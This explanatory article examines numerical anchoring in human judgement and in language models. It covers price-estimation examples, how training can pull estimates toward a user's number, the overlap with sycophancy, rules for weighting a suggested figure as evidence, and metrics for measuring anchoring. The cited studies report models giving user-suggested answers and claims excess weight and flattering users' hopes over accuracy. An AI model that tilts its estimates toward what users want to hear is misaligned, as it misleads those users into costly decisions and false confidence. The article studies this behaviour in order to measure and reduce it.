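# Numerical anchors in user requests and how language models should answer them

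## What an anchor is and how a language model comes to give a number

Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate toward an available number by more than the evidence justifies. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s. It also occurs in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People frequently ask these systems for estimates, and they often include a number of their own in the question.

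Suppose someone selling a used car gives a language model the make, year, mileage and state of the bodywork, then writes, "I'm hoping to get $14,000. What is it worth?" The model answers $12,000, but it would have answered about $9,500 if the seller hadn't mentioned the $14,000. The seller advertises the car at $12,000, turns down a fair offer in the first week, and still has it two months later. The seller has no way of noticing the error, because they never see the answer the model would have given without their figure.

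The $14,000 here is an anchor, a number in a prompt (the text a user gives the model) that may move the model's estimate, whether or not it bears on the question. It is also a hoped-for figure, which is an anchor that the user wants to be true or wants to reach and gives without evidence that it is likely. The $9,500 is the baseline estimate, the same model's answer to the same request without the anchor. Anchoring is the part of the shift from the baseline that the anchor's value as evidence does not justify. If the seller had mentioned a dealer's written offer of $14,000, the offer would be evidence of the car's value, and the model should answer well above $9,500.

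### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. The medians differed by 20 points and the wheel's numbers by 55, so the ratio of the two differences, called the anchoring index, was a little over a third. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

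People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 512 for students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8 and 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1. The correct answer is 40,320. In five seconds a person can do only the first few multiplications and must guess the rest, and the guess stays too close to the partial product.

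Later researchers have mostly used one of two procedures. In the standard one, which follows the wheel of fortune experiment, participants first judge whether the answer is higher or lower than some number and then give their own estimate. In the other, called "incidental" anchoring, a number is in view but nobody asks participants about it. A well-known example is the claim that people will pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

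### How well the findings have held up

Results for the two procedures differ greatly. The broadest evidence for the standard one comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 2,601 measured effects. On average, the gap between two groups' mean answers was 0.825 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread). If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average member of a high-anchor group above roughly 80 percent of a low-anchor group. The effect stays large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the measured effects vary widely, and about 94 percent of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than chance.

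According to the same meta-analysis, anchoring is weaker or absent when the number is random, when it measures something other than the quantity being estimated, and when people have a financial reason to be accurate. The most famous demonstration of anchoring, which took its number from a wheel of fortune, therefore used a kind of number that has a relatively weak effect across the pooled studies.

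Klein and colleagues (2014) also found strong anchoring in a large replication project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They asked 6,344 people across 36 samples four estimation questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. Anchoring was among the largest of the 13 effects they tested, and its standardized size was larger than in the original study. But they changed the procedure slightly by presenting the anchor as information instead of first asking whether the answer was higher or lower. Participants had some reason to use that information, so it is harder to say how much of the shift in their estimates was an error.

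The evidence that people anchor on incidental numbers, those merely in view, is weak. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three studies of price estimates and found no statistically significant effect from incidental numbers, but a robust effect from the standard procedure. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated one of the original incidental studies. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists their result as a standardized difference of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original. Shanks and colleagues conclude that people anchor only on numbers they have had to think about.

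### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves away from it in the right direction, and stops too soon. This explanation fits the multiplication task well, since the students had a half-finished result to start from.

A second explanation, which psychologists call selective accessibility, is that an anchor affects which facts people recall. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 5,000 miles first considers whether it might be 5,000 miles long, and recalls facts that fit, such as how many states it passes through. Those facts are still in mind when the person estimates the length, which makes the estimate higher.

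The third explanation treats anchoring as a rational way to save effort. Each further adjustment takes time and attention and improves accuracy a little less than the one before. A person who stops when the next adjustment is no longer worth the effort will usually stop on the anchor's side of the truth, without having reasoned badly. On this view, anchoring should shrink when people are paid for accuracy and grow when thinking is harder. The 1974 result and the meta-analysis disagree about the effect of payment. The evidence on difficulty supports this view somewhat better. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, people anchored more under cognitive load, meaning that they had something else to keep in mind. Other researchers looked for a similar effect of time pressure and did not find one.

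None of these accounts explains everything. In *Biased calculations*, Smith and Windschitl (2011) asked 75 students whether the sum of three numbers, such as 728 + 136 + 545, was higher or lower than a number they were told was randomly generated. The students then gave their own answer. They saw the problem for either 4 or 15 seconds. Their answers moved toward the random number, and there were signs that they moved further in the 4-second condition. In a second study, with 32 students, the true sums were between 4,000 and 8,000, and the anchors were absurd, either below 1,000 or above 11,000. Answers still moved toward the anchors, and this time the effect was clearly stronger under the shorter time limit.

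People seem to have no reason to begin a sum from a random number and adjust, and there are no facts about 728 + 136 + 545 to recall selectively. Smith and Windschitl favor a simpler process called priming, in which seeing a number makes similar numbers, or just the idea of "large" or "small," come to mind more easily. The samples were small and made up of psychology students, but the result suggests that people can anchor in more than one way. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, based on the eye movements of people making estimates. "Anchoring" is best understood as the name of a pattern in answers that several causes can produce, so finding the pattern in a language model is, by itself, weak evidence about its cause.

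### How a language model produces an estimate

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system then picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model produces a price the same way, token by token, and has no separate store of prices in which to look up a car.

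Say the model is about to complete "The car is worth about $" and the price takes two tokens, "9" and ",500". Write *x* for everything before the price, including the user's request. Then

P("9,500" given *x*) = P("9" given *x*) × P(",500" given *x* and "9").

Both factors depend on *x*, which contains the anchor. In an invented example, the model might give a 60 percent probability to "9" as the first token and 5 percent to "12" when the request doesn't include the hoped-for figure. With "I'm hoping to get $14,000" in the request, both probabilities might become 30 percent. The anchor has shifted the whole distribution over possible prices, and the user sees a single draw from it.

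This is why any number in a prompt *can* change an estimate, though not every number necessarily will. Models learn during training to give some parts of a prompt almost no weight, and a good model asked for the boiling point of water should give the same answer whatever order number appears at the top of the message. But a model has to learn this case by case, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will. People may be unaffected by the number in a restaurant's name because they never think about it. A language model takes the whole prompt as input, so the human evidence on incidental numbers doesn't tell us whether such a number will change the model's estimate.

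Language models often sample their answers randomly, so the same request can produce different estimates on different tries, and comparing one answer with the anchor to one without it proves very little. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on. If the reasoning begins with "the seller is aiming for $14,000, so let's see whether that is realistic," the anchor is now in the text twice, and the rest of the appraisal depends on a passage about $14,000.

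### The three stages of training

The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. They first train a model to predict the next token across a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably act as an assistant. Given the car seller's request, it might continue with a second advertisement. A base model is likely to learn that answers tend to lie near the numbers in questions. When someone on a car forum asks whether $14,000 is a fair price, most of the replies will mention figures close to that, if only because few people ask about prices that are far off. Moving toward the anchor therefore often makes the model's predictions more accurate, so a pull toward the user's number can exist before anyone has trained the model to be agreeable or helpful.

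The second stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. After this training, the model responds to the car seller with an appraisal. It also picks up habits from the examples, including whether to open with a figure the user has mentioned, correct it, or leave it out.

In the third stage, preference training, the model learns from judgments about which of two or more answers is better. Developers can train on these judgments directly or use them to build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the first model's answers. Someone comparing two appraisals of a car they have never seen, one at $9,500 and one at $12,500, knows what the seller was hoping for but not what the car is worth. If such judges even slightly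 favor the answer the seller would welcome more, the model will learn the same preference.

### Anchoring and sycophancy

That worry is about sycophancy, which means agreeing with what a user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. It is easy to confuse with anchoring because both can leave the seller with the same inflated price. But anchoring requires only a number. Nobody in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment believed that the wheel's number had anything to do with the United Nations, and nobody wanted the answer to be 65. Sycophancy requires a user with a belief or a wish, and it can happen without a number, as when a model praises a weak poem because its author is proud of it.

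A hoped-for figure such as the seller's $14,000 can influence a model's answer both because it is a number in the prompt and because it is what the seller would like to hear. To separate these effects, we could change the request so that 14000 is the listing's reference number and no target price is mentioned. Any remaining pull toward 14,000 can't come from a tendency to please the seller, because the number no longer shows what the seller hopes for. The comparison is rough, since a reference number is less obviously about money than a target price is, and it might have no effect on the answer for that reason alone.

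Another way to tell anchoring from sycophancy is to use a request in which the user mentions one number but hopes for a different one. A car owner who writes "I'm dreading a repair bill of $4,000" mentions a high number and hopes for a low one. Anchoring would raise the model's estimate toward $4,000, while telling the owner what they want to hear would lower it. This doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the owner may also believe the bill will be $4,000, and a sycophantic model could agree with that belief instead of giving the low estimate the owner hopes for.

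## Deciding what a number in a request should do to the estimate

A homeowner describes a kitchen renovation to a language model, asks what it will cost, and mentions the number 40,000. Without that number, the model would have estimated $64,000. Whether it should give a lower figure depends on the number's role in the request, which is usually clear from the homeowner's wording.

| What the homeowner writes | Role of the number | Cost estimate | Plan for the work |
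|---|---|---|---|
| "A contractor quoted $40,000" | Evidence | May move toward $40,000 | May change if the estimate does |
| "I have $40,000" | Limit | Stays at $64,000 | Should change to fit the money |
| "I hope it costs $40,000" | Wish | Stays at $64,000 | May include optional savings |
| "I live at number 40,000" | Noise | Stays at $64,000 | Stays the same |

A model can sort a number by first asking whether it would probably have been different if the job were more expensive. A contractor who has seen the kitchen would quote more for a more expensive job, so the quote is evidence about the cost. The homeowner's savings and house number don't depend on the price of cabinets. If a number isn't evidence about the cost, it is a limit if it restricts what the user can do, a wish if it only describes what they would like, and noise otherwise.

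The same number in a request can be both a limit and a piece of evidence. If a user writes, "I've budgeted $40,000 because that's what my neighbor paid," the model should use the neighbor's price to help estimate the cost and keep the plan within the budget.

Limits are easy to mishandle because a good answer to a request with a budget often does contain the budget figure. If the model drops the stone counters and keeps the old layout, the smaller job may well cost $40,000, and the model can correctly say so. But it shouldn't price the original kitchen at $40,000 just because that is what the homeowner has. When the figure is a wish, the model shouldn't shrink the job unasked, since the homeowner may be willing to pay the full $64,000.

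How much weight the quote deserves also depends on what the homeowner is asking. A fixed-price quote nearly settles what this contractor will charge, but it is only one piece of evidence about what such a kitchen normally costs.

### How much weight evidence deserves

Suppose the baseline estimate and the suggested figure each equal the true cost plus some error. Call the typical size of these errors (their standard deviations) s0 for the baseline and sa for the suggestion. Assume for now that both errors average out to zero and that neither helps to predict the other. The model can combine the two figures by giving a weight *w* to the suggestion:

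new estimate = (1 − w) × baseline + w × suggestion

The average squared error of this combination is (1 − w)² × s0² + w² × sa². It is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, that is, where w × sa² = (1 − w) × s0². Solving for *w* gives

w = s0² / (s0² + sa²).

Statisticians call one divided by the squared error a figure's precision, and under this rule each figure counts in proportion to its precision.

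Suppose the baseline is $64,000 with a typical error of $5,000, and a contractor quotes $78,000 with a typical error of $10,000. In thousands, the weight on the quote is w = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 78 = 66.8, or $66,800. The typical error falls from $5,000 to about $4,500. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the same rule as w = r / (1 + r), where *r* is the precision of the advice relative to that of the earlier estimate. Here *r* is 0.25, so w is again 0.2.

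A pure wish has no connection to the cost. We can treat its error as unlimited, which makes *w* zero and leaves the estimate at $64,000.

The assumptions behind the formula often fail. The contractor and the model may both rely on the same published price guides, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation between the errors in this example is 0.5, the best weight on the quote is zero.\* An honest, reasonably accurate quote can therefore deserve no weight if it mostly repeats information the model has already used.

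Errors may also be mostly in one direction. Some contractors quote low to win the job and bill for extras later. If final bills ran 15 percent above quotes on average, the model should raise the $78,000 quote to about $90,000 before averaging it with the baseline. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues use the term "motivational vigilance" for this kind of attention to a source's intentions and incentives, for example in a sales pitch.

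Finally, the two figures may describe different jobs. With the $40,000 quote and the same typical errors, the formula gives $59,200. But if the errors are $5,000 and $10,000, the two figures should typically differ by about $11,000, and these differ by $24,000. The contractor may have left out the appliances, or one of the figures may be much less reliable than assumed, so finding out what the quote covers will help more than averaging.

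A model also needs an estimate of its own error. Comparing its past estimates for similar jobs with the final bills is a better guide to that error than asking it the same question many times and looking at the spread of answers. The spread isn't enough because a model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

\* *With correlated errors, w = (s0² − c) / (s0² + sa² − 2c), where c is the correlation multiplied by s0 and sa. Here c = 0.5 × 5 × 10 = 25, so the numerator is 25 − 25 = 0.*

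### The half-or-double test

If a wish should have no weight, its size shouldn't affect the estimate. Testers can check this by halving or doubling the amount the user hopes for and seeing whether the estimate changes. A homeowner who hopes for $20,000 and one who hopes for $80,000 should both hear $64,000. The test also works for limits and noise, and testers don't need to know the true cost to run it.

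A model could pass the first test by ignoring everything users tell it, so it needs a second test in which the number is evidence. If the contractor had quoted $88,000 instead of $78,000, the estimate should have been about $2,000 higher.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) shows why both tests are necessary. The study gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. Half of the suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 percent of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were only 27 percent for Opus and 98 percent for Sonnet. Opus looks much better than Sonnet if only user suggestions are tested, but it resisted them partly because it resisted suggestions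 in general.

The published test most similar to the half-or-double test uses claims rather than amounts. For *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote prompts about 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one while trying not to add new evidence. Other language models then judged how much support each prompt and each reply expressed for the claim. The score is the slope of the reply's support on the prompt's support, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the model's support doesn't change with the user's belief, and 20 means that it changes about a fifth as much. When users were mainly asking questions, scores for the leading models ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

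All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task instead, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. If numbers work the same way, "Write a schedule for my $40,000 kitchen renovation" is a harder test than "What will my kitchen cost?", because the figure is a premise of the task. Anyone testing a model should include both kinds of request.

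### Hard cases

**Private knowledge.** Suppose the homeowner hopes to pay $40,000 because their brother, a plumber, will work for free. The brother's help is a fact about the job, so the estimate should fall by what his labor would have cost. The hoped-for figure itself should not affect the estimate, which should be the same whether the homeowner hopes to pay $20,000 or $80,000. If the homeowner writes "I think it will be about $40,000" and gives no reason, they may know something about the house that their description left out. Asking where the figure comes from is more useful than guessing how much weight to give it, since the reason may change the estimate by much more or much less than the number would.

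A hoped-for price usually carries a little information, since someone who hopes to pay $40,000 for a kitchen has probably heard of kitchens at around that price. But if such hopes typically miss by $30,000 and the baseline estimate typically misses by $5,000, the hope should get a weight of only 0.027. That would lower the estimate by about $650, which is too little to matter after rounding. Setting the weight to zero therefore loses almost no accuracy, and it removes the risk of giving the hope far too much weight.

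This argument fails when the model's own estimate is poor. With a baseline error of $30,000, the formula gives the hope half the weight and produces an estimate of $52,000. Even then, the model should adjust the hope for bias, because buyers tend to hope for low prices and sellers for high ones. If homeowners on average hoped to pay 30 percent less than they ended up paying, a hope of $40,000 would point to a cost of about $57,000. With a baseline error this large, the model should also give a wide range and ask for more details about the job.

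**An expert of unknown quality.** "My friend is an architect and says $78,000" could be a careful estimate or an offhand guess. The combined estimate is $71,000 if the architect's typical error is $5,000, and about $64,800 if it is $20,000. Whether the architect has seen the plans is probably a better guide to the error than the job title. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight claimed expertise should get, and argue that it depends on the stakes and on the role we want the system to play. Current models offer little guidance. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that most of 27 models were poor at telling helpful outside information from harmful.

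Sometimes a request includes a number without saying what it is, as in "Kitchen renovation, 12 square meters, 40,000. What will it cost?" The number could be a budget, a hope or a quote. A sensible procedure is to work out the estimate under each reading and check whether the difference matters. The estimate stays at $64,000 if the number is a budget or a hope, and falls to $59,200 if it is a quote with a weight of 0.2. This difference is smaller than the baseline's typical error, so the model can answer at once and say that it treated the $40,000 as a budget. The homeowner can correct it if that is wrong.

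The model should ask first when different readings of the number would lead to different decisions and the user can easily clarify. If the homeowner is about to sign a contract, it matters a great deal whether the $40,000 is a firm quote. If nobody can reply, as when a program sends the request, the model has to state its assumption and go ahead.

A model may also misjudge what the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that models flatter people partly because they underestimate how often people want information rather than reassurance. If a user says "I hope it costs $40,000" and asks for the cost, the model should estimate the cost.

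### Isn't it sensible to move toward a number that someone mentions?

People usually mention things for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners rely on this, assuming that what a speaker says is relevant, truthful and about as detailed as it needs to be. On this view, a model that moves its estimate toward the user's number is doing what a good listener would do, and it is unfair to call the shift a bias.

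If someone asks "Is $40,000 reasonable for a kitchen like this?", they have probably seen a quote or an advertisement, so the number deserves some weight even though they name no source. The precision of a number can also be informative. A figure of $41,350 suggests that somebody added up a list of items. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that people place more confidence in estimates expressed in finer units, but not when they doubt that the speaker is being cooperative.

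Research on human anchoring partly supports the objection. Random numbers have a weaker effect than others in the large meta-analysis of anchoring studies, as we would expect if people were responding to relevance. In the standard experiment, described in *Anchoring effect*, the instructions stress that the numbers are random so that participants won't read anything into them. Yet people's answers to sums still moved toward numbers they had been told were random. And in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023), an online experiment on what people think goods are worth, telling participants more about how the anchor had been chosen made anchoring stronger, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

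The objection's main weakness is that a number can be relevant to the conversation without being evidence about the cost. When a homeowner planning a kitchen renovation says "I have $40,000," their wish to stay within their means fully explains why they mentioned it, so a listener has no reason to infer that the kitchen costs about that much. Even when a number is evidence, it should shift the estimate only as much as its precision warrants.

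*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used a design that can distinguish anchoring from reasonable use of a number. Models answered factual questions after seeing a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random number generator, and others to a reliable reference source. Only the reference figure should affect a model's estimate, though Jhang notes that a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore both. When asked for a single estimate, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an anchoring index of about 0.95 for the random numbers, meaning it adopted them almost completely. This was unjustified because the numbers were irrelevant. The average indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were small.

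### Sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating

The weighting formula is a special case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability someone should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence. Several researchers now use the rule to define sycophancy because it allows a user's opinion to count as evidence, whereas simpler tests treat any change of answer as a failure.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a deal. They used prompts with no opinion, with a prediction from a named stranger, and with a prediction from the user. The shift from the first to the second shows how the model treats an opinion as evidence. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

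When asked directly for a probability, all six off-the-shelf models shifted further in response to the user's opinion than to a stranger's. The extra shift would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 52 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and to about 76 percent in the smallest Llama model. The comparison assumes that the user's opinion is worth no more than a stranger's. That is reasonable for a negotiation neither of them took part in, but less reasonable when the user is the homeowner, who has seen the kitchen.

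Atwell and colleagues' second measure avoids this comparison. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before it saw a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence. The model's error is the difference between that probability and the one it states. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion generally made the error larger. When it had underreacted, the opinion usually made the error smaller, which the researchers describe as being right for the wrong reason. This measure tests consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that starts from a badly wrong kitchen price and updates it exactly as Bayes' rule requires would have no error.

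Later definitions of sycophancy differ in how much they allow a model to treat a user's claim as evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a rate that runs from 0, where the model always reports its own view, to 1, where it always follows the user. A rate of 0 is right when the user's opinion adds no information, but it would be a mistake for the $78,000 quote, which does add some. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy about facts as giving a user's claim more weight than its support justifies. They consider only the support available at the time, so a model is right to give no weight to an unsupported hope, even if the hope later comes true.

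They also tested whether models were trying to please the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference to how far it followed the user's false belief. Some of what looks like flattery may therefore be a general habit of giving too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. Two other papers are consistent with this. In one experiment in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models had to update an estimated rate after 16 new observations. There was no user to please, but the models gave the new data a weight between 0.32 and 0.38, when the correct weight was 0.20. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that after opposing advice, a model could become far less confident in its first answer than an ideal observer would be.

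Giving the user's number too much weight can also make the user overconfident, because they treat the model's answer as a second opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person becomes more confident, without getting any closer to the truth, if they don't realize that the evidence they receive was chosen to fit their guess. They then had 557 people try to work out a hidden rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. Of those using the ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sequences that fit the rule.

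The same problem can arise even when a model weights the evidence correctly. A homeowner who is told "$66,800" may take it as independent support for the contractor's $78,000 quote, although the model already used that quote to reach $66,800. If the model also gives its estimate without the quote, $64,000, the homeowner can see how much the quote added.

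## How to measure how far a number moves a model

A tester can measure how far a number moves a model's estimate by asking the same question many times with the number and many times without it, then comparing the two sets of answers.

### Running the test

The model should be unable to answer the questions from memory but able to make a sensible guess. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) describes SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions about facts chosen because models had probably not memorized them, such as how many centimeters the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. A question about the price of an invented car or kitchen also works, because it has no published answer.

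The next step is to ask each question repeatedly with no anchor. These baseline estimates show the model's usual answer and how much its answers vary, which helps in choosing the anchors. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked one group of people for estimates without anchors, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. This makes the anchors about equally extreme for every question, whatever its units. The method works less well for a language model that gives nearly the same answer every time, because the two percentiles almost coincide. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) had two models price a T-shirt and set four of their eight anchors 20 or 55 percent above or below each model's median price.

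The anchored versions should match the baseline in everything except the anchor. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of templates with the same scenario details, so that only the anchoring question differs.

Each answer should come from a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stay close to it, which makes the effect look smaller. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) had models price the same cheap necklace in photographs with different outfits. When Claude saw both photographs in the same session, it priced the necklace 1.48 times as high in a formal photograph as in one taken in a yard. The gap was larger when the sessions were independent.

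Finally, the tester must extract one number from each answer. If a model writes "You're hoping for $14,000, but $9,500 is more realistic," software that takes the first dollar figure will wrongly record that the model adopted the anchor. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, avoided this by requiring the answer on a final line in a fixed format. Testers should also count refusals and unreadable answers for each version. If a model refuses more often when it sees an absurd anchor, the remaining answers may not be typical.

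### The anchoring index and the pull share

Jacowitz and Kahneman's index compares the answers after a high anchor with those after a low one:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Their average for people was 0.49. The formula uses medians because estimates are often lopsided, and a few huge answers can raise the mean a lot.

The pull share needs only one anchor, but it also needs the baseline:

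pull share = (median after anchor − baseline median) / (anchor − baseline median)

Suppose a model's median estimate for a used car is $9,500. Adding an unrelated reference number of 14,000 to the request raises the median to $11,300, while adding 5,000 instead lowers it to $8,600.

- Anchoring index: (11,300 − 8,600) / (14,000 − 5,000) = 0.30
- Pull share of the high anchor: (11,300 − 9,500) / (14,000 − 9,500) = 0.40
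- Pull share of the low anchor: (8,600 − 9,500) / (5,000 − 9,500) = 0.20

Both anchors are $4,500 from the baseline, so the index is the average of the two pull shares. (When the distances differ, the farther anchor counts for more.) Because it is an average, the index doesn't show that the high anchor moved the model's price twice as far as the low one did. It can also miss a shift that both anchors cause in the same direction. If the medians had been $11,300 and $10,400, the index would be only 0.10, even though the model had raised its price both times.

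The pull share is misleading when the anchor is close to the baseline. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini's average price without a suggestion was $56.97. Suggesting $58 raised the average by $3.55, a pull share of 3.4 when calculated from the means. The model reacted to being given a suggestion at all, and dividing by a distance of only $1.03 inflated the result. For anchors this close, the shift in dollars is more informative.

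The choice of baseline also matters. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* uses the pull share formula, which it calls the "anchoring index." Respondents found it hard to estimate how common these diseases were without a hint, so the researchers used an official figure instead of a baseline median. With that baseline, people who would have guessed too high even without an anchor will seem to have moved toward a high anchor.

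Neither measure separates anchoring from a sensible use of evidence. The pull share is the same as the weight *w* in the formula for combining a baseline with a suggested figure. If a contractor's quote deserves a weight of 0.2 and its pull share is 0.5, only the remaining 0.3 is anchoring. An unrelated number deserves no weight, so its whole pull share is anchoring. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports an average index of 0.61 among players of a prediction game, higher than Jacowitz and Kahneman's figure. But most of the anchors in the game were true and relevant, such as the longest recent flight time on the route, so the players had good reason to move partway towards them.

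### Quantities that span orders of magnitude

Suppose a model estimates a city's yearly water use at 10 million cubic meters without an anchor, 5 million after an anchor of 1 million, and 20 million after an anchor of 100 million. The pull share is 0.56 for the low anchor and 0.11 for the high one, and the index is 0.15. The pull shares differ even though each anchor is a factor of ten away from the original estimate and each shifts the estimate by a factor of two.

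Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal distances. Jhang uses this version:

logarithmic index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

In this example, also invented, it gives ln(4) / ln(100) = 0.30, and both pull shares are 0.30 when calculated from logarithms.

The Chinese study objects that logarithms alter the data and so distort the results. The right choice depends on what kind of error matters. Logarithms suit a set of questions whose answers range from a few centimeters to billions of trees, but someone selling one car will care about the error in dollars. The logarithmic version also can't handle zero or negative estimates, which can occur with temperatures or losses.

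### Relative error

Huang and colleagues used a different measure for unrelated numbers. One of their questions asks how many billion trees there are in the Amazon rainforest, after a statement that there are 939 socks in your drawer. They paired each answer given with the anchor with one given without it:

relative error = average of |anchored answer − baseline answer| / baseline answer

Despite its name, this metric measures how far the answer is from the model's own baseline, not from the truth. It also doesn't account for how far away the anchor was or whether the answer moved toward it.

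The larger problem is that the absolute value counts every difference as positive, so the small differences that usually occur between answers to the same question never cancel out. If a model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 percent of their mean, two random answers differ by about 20 percent of that mean on average. The model would then have a relative error of about 0.2 even with no anchoring.

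Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its relative error was above 0.2 and a significance test found a difference between the paired answers. The significance test rejects most cases of pure noise. But with 100 pairs and this much variation, a real shift of 7 percent would usually pass the test, and random variation would then push the relative error over the cut-off. The researchers also dropped the largest and smallest 15 percent of answers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A better solution is to keep the sign, counting movement toward the anchor as positive and movement away from it as negative.

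They also took the absolute value of the anchoring index, because some models moved away from the anchors on a few questions. Under this method, a model with an index of 0.3 on half the questions and −0.3 on the other half would average 0.3, even though its average movement toward the anchors is zero.

### Distances between whole distributions

An anchor can change how a model's answers are distributed without changing the median. The total variation distance measures any such change:

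total variation distance = ½ × sum over all possible answers of |P(answer without anchor) − P(answer with anchor)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. A distance of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the probability has moved to different answers. The measure doesn't show where it went, so moving 30 percent of the probability from $9,500 to $9,600 counts the same as moving it to $14,000 or $5,000.

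Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, calculated this distance over nine fixed answers to each question, and checked separately that the average estimate had moved toward the anchor. They could read the probabilities directly from the models, but someone who can only collect answers must estimate the distance from samples, and random variation inflates that estimate. With nine equally likely answers and 100 samples of each version, the estimated distance averages about 0.16 even if the anchor has no effect. Comparing two batches of baseline answers shows how much of a measured distance is noise.

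### Counting exact matches

The exact-adoption rate is the share of answers that equal the anchor. It is easy to understand, but like the other measures, it needs a baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 priced Cohen and Hage-Youssef's T-shirt at exactly $65 in 33 percent of its baseline answers, so a 33 percent adoption rate for a $65 anchor would show no effect.

The rate also misses answers that are close to the anchor but don't match it exactly. When the suggestion was $70, GPT-5.4 Mini gave exactly $70 in 7 percent of its answers but came within $2 of it in 85 percent. Cohen and Hage-Youssef report both figures, which is good practice.

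A model's match rate can fall while its answers get worse. In a follow-up to the experiments on random and reliable sources, Jhang had models answer probability questions on scales smaller than 0 to 100. The models repeated numbers from the question much less often, but their errors grew. The numbers may simply have been harder to repeat on the new scales.

### Misleading questions and answer formats

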